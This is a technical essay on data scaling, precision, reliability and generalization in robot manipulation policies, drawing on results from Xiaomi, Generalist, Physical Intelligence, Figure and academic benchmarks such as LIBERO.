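A household robot that fails a quarter of the time is not much use, so it is tempting to ask how much data would bring failures down to 1%. Xiaomi's figures allow a rough calculation. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours the data doubled three times and failures fell from 47% to 25%. If failures follow a power law, as they did on the three tasks in *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the exponent is

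α = ln(47/25) / ln(8) ≈ 0.30.

Getting from 25% to 1% means dividing the failure rate by 25. With this exponent that takes log₂(25) / 0.30, or about 15 more doublings, and

20,000 hours × 2^15.3 ≈ 800 million hours.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The three curves in the table all match the measured success rates at 2,500 and 20,000 hours, and at 10,000 hours they come within about one percentage point of the measured rate of about 69%.

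| Curve | Success at 10,000 hours | Success at 100,000 hours | Data needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 69% | 85% | 800 million hours |
| Power law, floor at 5% failures | 69% | 84% | Never reaches 99% |
| Log-linear | 68% | 92% | 190,000 hours |

On the log-linear curve, Xiaomi would need only about twice the data it already has. But that curve cannot hold indefinitely, because it soon passes 100%. The fit by Zheng and colleagues for human video, L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D), has the same problem. They describe D as a number of hours, but the formula gives sensible values only if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, which is impossible as long as people do the same task in slightly different ways. The line must bend at some point, but measurements up to 20,000 hours do not show where.

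Small measurement errors also matter a great deal. If the true failure rate at 20,000 hours were 20% instead of 25%, the power law would give about 30 million hours, and at 30% it would give 140 billion. Errors of this size are quite possible, because the number of trials may have been small. The success rates for shoes with the three model sizes (58%, 75% and 92%) match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

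The result is close to Goldberg's 876 million hours only by coincidence, because that figure isn't based on how often robots fail. With a target failure rate of 2%, the same calculation would have given about 80 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that only the pretraining data changes, whereas any company would change other things too. Generalist reached up to 99% success on some tasks with a few hundred hours of data for those tasks. The estimate of 800 million hours would apply, at best, to a robot that had to become reliable in unfamiliar homes through more pretraining alone.

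Xiaomi could test the curves fairly cheaply by repeating its comparison with the full 100,000 hours. A success rate near 92% would favour the log-linear curve over both power laws. The two power laws' predictions would still differ by only a percentage point, so distinguishing them would take far more data or a very large number of trials.

### Prediction error and finished tasks

Many scaling curves show prediction error because developers can measure it without running a robot. They set aside some recordings, have the policy predict the next movements in them, and compare the predictions with what the person did. Generalist, Xiaomi, Zhao and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all found that robots generally did better as this error fell. But in all four cases extra data lowered the error, and other changes that lower it may not help a robot finish a task.

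Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, directly compared policies' prediction error with their success on a real robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a simple task, picking up a green ball with a cheap robot arm and dropping it in a basket. The policies were then tested in 930 trials on the real arm, and the one with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of its 110 attempts.

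The arm never moved in 96% of its trials. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator acted, and the policy had learned to hold still. The recordings set aside for testing began with the same pause, so holding still counted as a correct prediction. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although the prediction error looked slightly worse. The trials also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations, which made the arm less likely to start.

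The ranking is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies on longer predictions than others, and longer predictions have larger errors. However, two of the policies predicted equally far ahead. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost identical, yet one succeeded in 38% of trials and the other in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which the arm never started, and the two policies did about equally well once it had.

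This was one task on one arm, but there are general reasons to expect such mismatches:

- Small mistakes lead a policy into situations, like the slipped towel, that recordings rarely contain.
- The error is an average over every moment of a task. A deviation of a few millimetres does no harm while the arm crosses the table and may ruin the grasp.
- There is often more than one good way to move. A policy that reaches for the right corner of a towel gets a poor score if the operator chose the left, even if it would have folded the towel perfectly.

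Success can also jump while prediction error falls smoothly. The robotics team at the Chinese carmaker XPENG pretrained versions of a humanoid's policy on 250 to 10,000 hours of data, mostly human video. *IronMind* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily throughout that range. But on six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the versions with 5,000 hours or less succeeded in at most 11.7% of attempts, while the version with 10,000 hours succeeded in 55%. Each version made 60 attempts, so the jump is too large to be luck in the trials, although another training run might have given a different result.

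A task with several steps can produce such a jump even if nothing changes suddenly inside the model. If a robot has to get ten steps right and each works 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of its attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 94% per step, it finishes 54%. It is unclear whether this happened at XPENG, but it shows why a team could see almost no progress for a long time and be wrong to give up.

The XPENG team also found a change that improved the model's predictions in tests on still images but made the robot perform worse. During pretraining, the team had the model predict depth, object features and future video frames as well as movements. The average error in predicted hand movements fell from 27.6 to 22.6 centimetres in the image tests, but the robot's success rate fell from 55% to 32%.

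### Smooth curves and missing principles

Success was still rising at the largest amounts of training data tested by Xiaomi, XPENG, and Zhao and colleagues, on tasks that included handling soft cloth and making tight insertions. These results are evidence against the claim that more data has already stopped helping robots.

These results are much weaker evidence about what happens later. While robots still fail a quarter of the time, a 5% floor on the failure rate barely changes the curve, as the table shows, and a 1% floor would be invisible. An average over several tasks can also keep rising after one of them has stopped improving. And a curve covers only the abilities that the test requires. If none of the tasks depends on feeling an object slip, the results cannot show whether a robot needs a sense of touch.

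A missing principle could show up as slow improvement, without any plateau. If a better method doubled Xiaomi's exponent to about 0.6, the same calculation would give 4 million hours instead of 800 million. A steadily falling curve therefore doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

Some changes of method have greatly improved results with the same data. When the XPENG team described hand movements relative to the camera instead of the robot's torso, the success rate with 10,000 hours of data rose from 27% to 55%. Wu and colleagues compared policies given a text instruction with policies shown a box around the right object. In a rubbish-disposal task with similar-looking distractors, the average score rose from below 50% with text to about 90% with the box. But the box gives the policy part of the answer, since a separate program has already found the object.

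To learn whether more data could replace such a change, researchers would have to measure performance across a range of data amounts, with and without the change. A comparison at a single amount is not enough. If the scaling exponent stays the same, the change has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, and a company with enough money could collect more recordings instead. If the change makes the curve steeper, its advantage grows with every doubling of the data, and a company that did without it would fall further behind.

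## Precision and reliability

Even the best policy in Xiaomi's comparisons failed in about a fifth of its attempts. A robot that works unattended has to fail far less often. Many jobs make this difficult because they require a long series of movements or leave only a millimetre of slack, so a small error can cause a failure.

### How small errors grow

A small mistake, like the slipped towel, can put a robot in a situation that no operator recorded. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from the recorded situations. Roboticists call this compounding error. Physical Intelligence, in *π∗0.6* (2025), says this is why imitation alone can quite easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but rarely every time.

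Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation that the expert would have got into. Then

extra cost ≤ T² · ε

The policy can make a mistake at each of T steps, with probability ε each time. In the worst case, a mistake spoils every later step, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most εT². For a task of 100 steps with one mistake per thousand steps, the bound is 10 spoiled steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

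An expert can improve on this by correcting the policy's own mistakes. In the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the policy attempts the task and the expert records what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The developers add these corrections to the old data, retrain the policy and repeat. After enough rounds the bound is, apart from a small constant,

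extra cost ≤ u · T · ε

Here ε measures errors in the situations the policy itself gets into, and u is the largest number of steps that one wrong action can spoil if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs two steps to recover, u is about 2, and with the same ε the 100-step task has 0.2 spoiled steps instead of 10.

This works only if mistakes are reversible. An operator can pick up a dropped towel and carry on, but after a dropped glass, u is as large as the rest of the task, and correction is not guaranteed to help.

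Both formulas describe the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach the quadratic bound, but a policy whose demonstrations include recoveries, like Tedrake's apple slicer, may do much better. The quadratic bound also soon stops being informative as jobs get longer. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs 1,500 commands for a 30-second job. With one slip per thousand commands, the formula gives an upper bound of 2,250 spoiled steps, more than the 1,500 steps in the job.

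Developers reduce the number of decisions by having the policy output movements in chunks. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) describes how this works. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.6 plans one second of movement at a time as 50 commands, and the robot might carry out the first 20 before the policy takes in new images. That reduces 1,500 decisions to 75.

Long tasks are less reliable even when one failure doesn't lead to another. If a task has twenty steps and each works 99% of the time, the robot completes the task in 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its attempts. To complete it 99% of the time, the robot could fail only one step in 2,000. Repairing failures may be easier than preventing them. If the robot notices and fixes nine out of ten failed steps, each step effectively works 99.9% of the time, and the robot completes the task in 98% of its attempts.

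### What a tighter fit costs

*The Curse of Precision*, published in July 2026, kept its tasks short and varied how precise the robot had to be. A team based mainly at Tsinghua University carried out more than 100 training runs in a simulator. In one task, a robot arm pushed a square peg into a square hole with 4 to 10 millimetres of clearance. In the others, it stacked slender blocks or rolled a ball through a circular target.

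More demonstrations reduced failures at every clearance, but they helped less when the fit was tight. On the fitted curves, doubling the data removed 39% of the failures at 10 mm and only 12% at 4 mm. The team then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is what the team calls the limit precision. As P approaches c, the fraction and N both grow without bound, and at c no number of demonstrations would be enough.

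For 50% success with the peg, the fitted values are m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 mm. At 10 mm, using natural logarithms,

ln N = 8.59 / (10 − 2.35) + 7.62 ≈ 8.74,

which makes N about 6,000. The table gives the results for two tighter fits as well. Its last column comes from the separate curves of failures against data that the team fitted at each clearance.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success, precision formula | Demonstrations for 50% success, separate curves |
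|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 mm | 52,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 mm | 370,000 | 47,000 |

The two columns should agree, because the team derived the precision formula from the separate curves, but at 4 mm they differ by a factor of eight. Every number in the table is also an extrapolation, since the training sets mentioned in the paper contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and each set produced a single policy. A tighter fit clearly needs far more data, but it is much less clear how steeply the requirement rises near the limit.

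The more useful finding is that the limit moved when the team changed the set-up:

- Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm.
- With clearer demonstrations, it fell to 1.27 mm.
- When only the positions of the objects varied, and not their sizes and angles, it fell to 1.00 mm.

A program generated all the demonstrations, and surprisingly, its less successful version produced the clearer ones. The cautious version made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole before pushing, and it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. But its recordings contain very similar images followed sometimes by a correction and sometimes by a push, so a policy that copies them can't tell which should come next. The direct version pushed straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The team discarded its failures and trained on the rest. Cowling's ball-picking arm had a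 related problem, since pauses in its demonstrations taught it to hold still.

The paper gives only c for the altered set-ups, so these rough estimates assume that m and n stay the same. At 5 mm, clearer demonstrations would cut the requirement from 52,000 to about 20,000, while removing the wrist camera would raise it to 3.6 million. A laboratory with a badly placed camera would gain more from moving it than from collecting more data.

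This favours Goldberg's position over the motion he moderated in Atlanta, because none of the three changes needed a new theory of intelligence or more data. The third change is also a reason to start in a factory, where, unlike in a home, engineers can set the size and angle of every part.

The experiments are weaker evidence that data eventually stops helping. No test used a clearance below 4 mm, so the 2.35 mm limit is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. The policies also learned each task from demonstrations of that task, without the large-scale pretraining on other tasks that companies now use.

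### GEN-1's 99%

Generalist's results for GEN-1 show how much difference such pretraining can make. The company compared GEN-1, which used about an hour of robot data per task, to GEN-0 and to a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
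| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

A few hundred demonstrations of jobs like these fit in an hour, far fewer than the 52,000 that the simulated peg task required for 50% success at 5 mm. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the large data requirements in *The Curse of Precision* clearly don't apply to every robot that starts from a pretrained model.

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because the two versions of GEN-0 differed in little else. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. Generalist's dataset roughly doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1. With the exponent of 0.30 from Xiaomi's results, a doubling would cut the failure rate from 36% to 29%. Even if a doubling halved the failure rate, GEN-1 would have failed 18% of the time, but it failed only 1% of the time.

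Most of that improvement therefore probably came from something other than the amount of data. Generalist also used more computing power, changed its pretraining and post-training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model runs on the robot, which is why it calls GEN-1 a system more than a model. The announcement doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't show whether data or method mattered more.

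Generalist also published long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, folded boxes 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. A standard rule of thumb is that a robot with no failures in n attempts probably has a true failure rate below 3/n, which is 3.5% for the T-shirts, 1.5% for the boxes and under 0.2% for the blocks. The rule applies only if nobody picked the run because it went well, and Generalist may have picked these runs for that reason. A robot with a 99% success rate would fold 200 boxes in a row without a failure about one time in seven.

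Whether 99% is enough depends on the job. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, so with a 99% success rate it would fail about twice an hour. Ambi's parcel sorters fail about as often, and they earn money with people on hand to help. In a house with nobody home, two failures an hour could leave a lot of mess. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs need higher success rates.

Repeating a known task also leaves out much of what makes housework hard. The robot had practised with the kind of box it would fold. A run of 200 boxes therefore tests whether it can cope with small differences in position, stuck cardboard and its own mistakes, but not whether it can find the boxes in a stranger's cupboard or fold one with an unfamiliar shape.

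GEN-1 seems to recover from some unexpected slips. When a washer shifted in its grip during a car-parts task, the robot might put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to adjust its hold, or use the other hand. Generalist says these recoveries were far outside the training data. If such behaviour is common, a good pretrained model already has some of the ability to recover that DAgger obtains through corrections. But the company gives only examples, so it is hard to know how often the robot recovers.

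Success rates are much lower on new tasks. In August 2026 the company tried a later model on ten short jobs, such as twisting the lid off a jar. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts after a single demonstration and in 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, cautioned that such results depend on how close a new task is to the pretraining data, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

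### Practice after imitation

Corrections from an operator address compounding error directly, because they show the policy what to do in the situations it gets into. Physical Intelligence used them to train π∗0.6, a version of π0.6 that also learns from its own attempts. The company argues that corrections alone are not enough, because an operator has to notice a mistake in time and fix it well, and can do little about movements that are only slightly slow or clumsy.

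Reinforcement learning can improve those too, but it first has to identify which action caused a failure. The company gives the example of a robot using an espresso machine. If the robot grasps the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle, it may struggle to insert it several seconds later.

Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, handles this in four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator takes over when it makes a serious mistake, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
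2. A second model learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished.
3. Software labels each action as good or bad according to how the prediction changes. A bad grasp makes success look further away, so it gets a bad label even if the robot fails only later.
4. The developers retrain the VLA on all the attempts, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, they always supply the "good" label, and the policy produces the kind of action that earned it.

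Unlike behaviour cloning, which would copy the failures, this method keeps them in the dataset and does not simply imitate them. Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on espresso making and on the hardest laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the hardest laundry task. In longer demonstrations, it made coffee from 5:30 a.m. until 11:30 p.m. and assembled 59 chocolate boxes for a factory.

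The company also tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. It laid out a shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to make this mistake, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the practice took at most 67 hours.

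Practice seems much more efficient than pretraining, which would need ten times as much data to halve failures at Xiaomi's scaling exponent. But practice improves only one task at a time, while pretraining helps with many.

### The last millimetre

Recap retrains the whole VLA between batches of attempts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a quicker method for the few seconds of a task that need the most precision. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes how a small network learns on the robot, with hundreds of updates a second, while the VLA stays fixed.

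The VLA supplies a compact summary of what it has extracted from the camera images and proposes a short chunk of movement, ã. The small network outputs an edited version, a. A second small network, the critic, learns to estimate Q, the value of making a movement in a given situation, from a person's verdict on each attempt. Training adjusts the first network to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

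−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the situation, including the VLA's summary. The first term rewards movements that the critic rates highly, and the second penalizes movements that differ from the VLA's proposal. A larger β keeps the robot closer to what it learned by imitation. Without the penalty, the robot would have to search every possible movement guided only by the critic.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four jobs: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The screw is particularly awkward because the tip of the screwdriver is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip. Rotating the grip by half a degree moves the tip by nearly a millimetre, which is enough to miss. Each policy started with 1 to 10 hours of teleoperated demonstrations. The robot then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to 5 hours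 of data.

Xu and colleagues report that a few hours of practice raised the robot's success rate at inserting the screw from 20% to 65%, though it still failed about a third of the time. Success rates on the cable and charger tasks were already high, and practice mainly made the robot faster at them.

The robot also found a technique for plugging in the Ethernet cable that none of the demonstrations contained. The original policy tended to approach the port, back away and try again. After practice, if the plug didn't go in at first, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it slightly until it did. This makes exact positioning less important, because the give in the parts helps to guide the plug. The robot did this using cameras and readings of its own position, although a sense of touch might well make such a technique easier to learn.

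These results are relevant to the limit in *The Curse of Precision*, which studied only behaviour cloning and suggested testing DAgger and reinforcement learning next. A robot that learns to wiggle a plug into place is no longer copying an expert, so a limit measured for copying may not apply to it. The screw and the simulated peg are different tasks, however, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

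The experiments don't show that trial and error always makes a robot more reliable than corrections would. *RL Token* compares the new method with DAgger only on the Ethernet task, where both had similar success rates and the advantage of reinforcement learning was again speed. The harder screw task would have been a better test because the original policy left much more room for improvement.

Practice does not replace data from other sources. On the Ethernet task, removing the penalty for straying from the VLA's proposal caused the largest drop in performance. Replacing the VLA's summary of the images with the output of a standard vision network halved the number of successful insertions in a given time. The small network could learn in minutes because it used the proposals and image summaries of a model trained on far more data.

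It also needed a lot of human help. Someone had to judge each attempt, step in when the robot got stuck and decide when the small network should take over from the VLA. In the Ethernet experiment, collecting 15 minutes of robot data took two hours because of equipment resets and other overhead.

Compounding error remained a problem. On the screw and zip-tie jobs, Xu and colleagues also had the robot do the whole task, starting with picking up the tool or the tie. Practice still helped, but success rates were lower than when the robot started just before the difficult part. This was because a poor grasp left the robot badly placed for the precise movement at the end.

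## New homes, objects and tasks

The robots that learned to drive screws and plug in cables practised on the same kinds of parts they later handled in tests. A household robot will not have practised in its owner's home, and some of its jobs will be unlike anything in its training data.

Developers call most tests of this ability zero-shot, but the term covers at least five kinds of novelty. Suppose a robot has learned to fold towels on a laboratory table:

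- It may have to fold them in a new place, such as a stranger's bedroom.
- The towel may be a new object, thicker or larger than any in the recordings.
- The policy may have to control a new robot, with longer arms or a different gripper.
- The job may be a new combination of known skills, such as taking the towel out of a dryer, folding it and putting it in a drawer.
- The job may need a wholly new skill. If no recording shows anyone twisting cloth, wringing out a wet towel is one.

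A new place or object mostly changes the camera images, so the policy can reuse its learned movements with small adjustments. A new combination requires those movements in an order that no recording contains, and a new skill requires movements that are missing from the data. A good score on one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence of performance on the others.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure's trials of Helix 2.5 in September 2026 tested new places and new objects but used familiar chores. Adcock (2026), who runs the company, announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted four hours of video of the robots at work in them. Figure had trained the robots to do all three chores with data from other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains. Before each trial, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels or bedding did not appear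 in the training data.

Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted an attempt as a failure if time ran out or a person had to step in for safety. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, gives the results for each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
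| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet flat and pulled up | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 | 40% |

Overall, 237 of 420 attempts succeeded, or 56%. The low score for tidying is probably due more to the number of toys than to the difficulty of picking one up. If each toy is an independent step, a robot that clears all 14 toys in 40% of attempts handles each one correctly about 94% of the time (0.40^(1/14)). The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel.

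Tony Zhao, head of the rival company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's own system had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because each of Figure's attempts involved four towels. Figure's rate works out to about 89% per towel, which still means its robots failed more than ten times as often per item, though the fabrics and conditions differed.

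Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot-control company Synapticon, went further and called the results proof that imitation learning does not generalize. He defines generalizing as working every time in a new place. That definition combines two separate problems, being unreliable and performing worse in new places. A robot that fails 44% of the time both in its own laboratory and in a stranger's house is unreliable, but it performs no worse in the house.

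爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports a comparison by Figure in which Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 homes as its predecessor, Helix 02, had done in a single place where Figure had collected training data. Helix 2.5 also needed half as much task data. If a robot fails about as often in a place it trained in, much of the difficulty comes from the chores rather than the unfamiliar rooms. But the two models had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how Helix 2.5 would have done in a place it had trained in.

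The largest effect came from pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people. An otherwise identical model without Index succeeded in about 9% of its attempts. The comparison is well controlled, but it probably overstates how much Index would help in practice. Both models started from random weights, so the one without Index also lacked the training on images and text that most VLAs begin with. Xiaomi's model without movement pretraining had that training, and it succeeded in 26% of attempts on different tasks.

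爱范儿 also reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index. Even a share that small can be a lot of video. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that contributors upload 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, so a chore that made up 1.9% of one day's uploads would account for about 800 hours. The policy may well have learned from thousands of people folding towels, so the trials are weak evidence of how it would handle chores that are rare in the data. The 30 homes may also be less varied than their number suggests, since 极客公园 thought that they still looked like well-lit show homes in the video.

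### Labels for good and bad recordings

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a VLA with which it set out to test new combinations of skills. Its training set is unusually mixed. Besides good demonstrations from many robots, it contains clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier policies being tested, and videos of people (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

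A policy that copies such a mixture tends to average the different ways of doing a task, as with the two corners of the towel, and here some of those ways are bad. Ai and colleagues therefore added labels to the prompt that accompanies each recording. In one example from the paper, the prompt lists the task (peel vegetables), the current step (pick up the peeler), the length of the whole recording (8,000 time steps), its quality (5 out of 5), and whether this part contains a mistake (it does not). People score the quality and mark the mistakes.

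During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the policy can work with an incomplete one. When the robot is used after training, the developers always request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast attempt, with a length shorter than all but 15% of the recordings for that task. The "good" label in Recap works in much the same way, but π0.7 has several labels, and they cover every task at once.

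To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They trained one model with the labels and one without on the best 30% of the recordings, then did the same with the best 50%, the best 80% and the full set. Models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the added recordings were worse, but adding those recordings could make models without labels perform worse.

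The unlabelled policy did not reliably improve with more recordings, so adding more of this kind would not have made up for the missing labels. The result covers only one chore, and the quality of the recordings fell as their number rose, so it does not show what would happen if a team kept adding good recordings.

Practice improves one task at a time, and the labels also reduce this drawback. The single general policy was trained on data that included attempts by specialist policies, which had practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It roughly matched each specialist.

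### A familiar chore on another robot

Folding a shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms was one of the hardest tests of π0.7. Nearly all of the company's folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot, and none came from the UR5e. The training data did include other jobs done with the UR5e arms, so the test measured a new pairing of a familiar task and a familiar robot.

The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ai and colleagues also asked ten of their most experienced operators, who had averaged 375 hours of teleoperation, to fold a shirt with the UR5e for the first time, and they succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The operators did somewhat better on a score that gives credit for partial progress, with 90.9% against the policy's 85.6%. They were unfamiliar with the robot and would presumably improve with a few hours of practice.

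In the recordings from the smaller robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, the policy instead gripped the cloth from straight above, a grip that suits the larger arms better.

Part of the improvement over earlier models came from generated pictures. A separate image model, pretrained on web data, takes the current camera views and the next instruction and generates a picture of what the cameras should see when that step is finished. The policy then produces movements to get from the current view to that picture. Ai and colleagues found that the pictures significantly improved folding on the UR5e. They suggest that the image model can infer by analogy what a half-folded shirt should look like in front of a different robot.

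Three months later, Google DeepMind (2026) was less optimistic, writing in its introduction to the Gemini Robotics 2 models that moving skills between robot bodies "remains incredibly difficult". The π0.7 results are consistent with this, because every robot in those experiments had the same basic kind of gripper, with two parallel jaws, and the policy never had to transfer a skill to a hand with fingers.

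### The air fryer

The most widely discussed example is a sweet potato. Physical Intelligence had not collected any demonstrations of cooking with an air fryer, so this was a test of a new combination, and possibly of a new skill. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes three versions of the test:

1. Given only the instruction to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts, did part of the job and did not finish.
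2. When a person talked it through the job, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", it did much better.
3. The developers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model that issues them automatically. With it, the robot could do the job without a person and without any new recordings of movements.

In the second version, the person supplied the plan for using the air fryer, so the policy did not work that out itself. It still had to connect each phrase to the right object and produce a suitable movement, which earlier models mostly failed to do.

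The company searched its data for the source of the skill. The closest robot recordings it found were two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some from DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different arm. The robot had more than these recordings to learn from. Ai and colleagues note that similar appliances also appear in human videos, and the policy started from a model already trained on a large amount of web data.

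People disagree about whether to call this composition, which means combining known skills for a new purpose. For example, a chatbot that can translate and can write computer formats can produce a translation in one of those formats. A sceptic would say that the policy is remixing recordings that happen to fit. 极客公园 sets out a version of this objection, in which the policy has learned to imitate in a wider range of situations but still doesn't understand the task, so outside that range it may keep repeating a movement that has already failed.

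Ai and colleagues concede that, with so much data, they cannot be certain which tasks are new, because a related behaviour may appear under a different label or as part of another task. They write that the model may mainly be remixing, but they consider remixing the essence of composition, and the result for the user is similar either way.

That is a fair answer for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but the distinction matters more for forecasts, because a policy that recombines parts of its training data is limited by which parts it has. One experiment supports this reading. It compared a model trained without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks with a model trained without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short jobs that were not in the training data, while the second did nearly as well as the model trained on all the data. Both had the same amount of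 data, so the difference came from variety.

Entirely new skills are harder to test than new combinations, and developers sometimes train on them indirectly. NVIDIA tested its GR00T N1.5 model on 12 tasks requiring actions for which the company had never collected teleoperated recordings. The model succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor, which could do little beyond repeating the pick-and-place tasks in its training data. But NVIDIA had trained the newer model on artificially generated examples of the same actions, and it leaves tests of entirely untrained actions to future work.

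### Learning from one demonstration

Showing a robot what to do is another way to compensate for missing data. Generalist's GEN-1.5 reached its 59% success rate this way on ten short tasks, which included opening a zip and taking money out of a wallet.

The method resembles putting an example into a chatbot's prompt. The policy takes in the last 30 seconds of video and movement. The developers fill 3 to 12 of those seconds with a recording of the job, often made by a person with handheld grippers, and leave the rest for what the robot is currently sensing. The policy then continues the pattern of movements without retraining. Generalist did not train it to do this. One of the company's guesses is that physical work is repetitive, so a network that learns to predict movements also learns to recognize a cycle and continue it.

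GEN-1.5 can also chain demonstrations. Generalist supplied one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in a row, adding connecting movements that neither recording contained. This is a new combination in a fairly strict sense, but Generalist presents it only as an example and doesn't give a success rate.

It is less clear that the ten jobs were new skills. Generalist did not build them into the pretraining data, but it did not remove similar ones either. The brief extra training that raised success to 83% changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. The company calls this process "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows" and infers that it mostly rearranged existing knowledge, which is close to what the sceptics mean by remixing.

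The best evidence that a robot can go beyond its training data comes from a test with a dustpan. Generalist briefly trained its model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan instead. The robot used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. But such a search can miss a movement that someone labelled differently, a problem Physical Intelligence had with its air fryer.

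The demonstration and the robot's recent observations have to share 30 seconds, which limits the method to short jobs. Generalist also says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those the model learns through further training.

### When small changes break a policy

Companies chose the new conditions in all of these tests themselves. Researchers who set out to make policies fail have found much bigger drops in performance. Several of their studies use LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. The objects in LIBERO's tests start in almost the same positions as in its training demonstrations, so a policy can do well by roughly replaying a memorized movement.

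*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested policies after changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Policies that had scored above 90% fell as low as zero. Some still made the same grasp when an irrelevant object replaced the target, and moved the same way when the instruction was gibberish.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar experiment with smaller changes. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position cut success from about 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions did little harm, but the policies tended to ignore the instructions altogether. When the robot always does the same job in a given scene, the instructions add no information, so the policy can learn the job without using them.

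This makes some other results ambiguous. The two Qwen policies that performed well on reworded instructions may have understood the new wording, or they may have been relying on the scene alone. A better test changes the meaning of the instruction and keeps the scene the same.

Ai and colleagues ran tests of this kind on physical robots. In their training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. They told π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the training data only showed food going from fridge to microwave. π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models on both tasks, but it needed the generated pictures to succeed on the microwave task. So a policy can follow instructions that contradict its training data, and the failures on LIBERO come partly from training on a few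 repetitive demonstrations.

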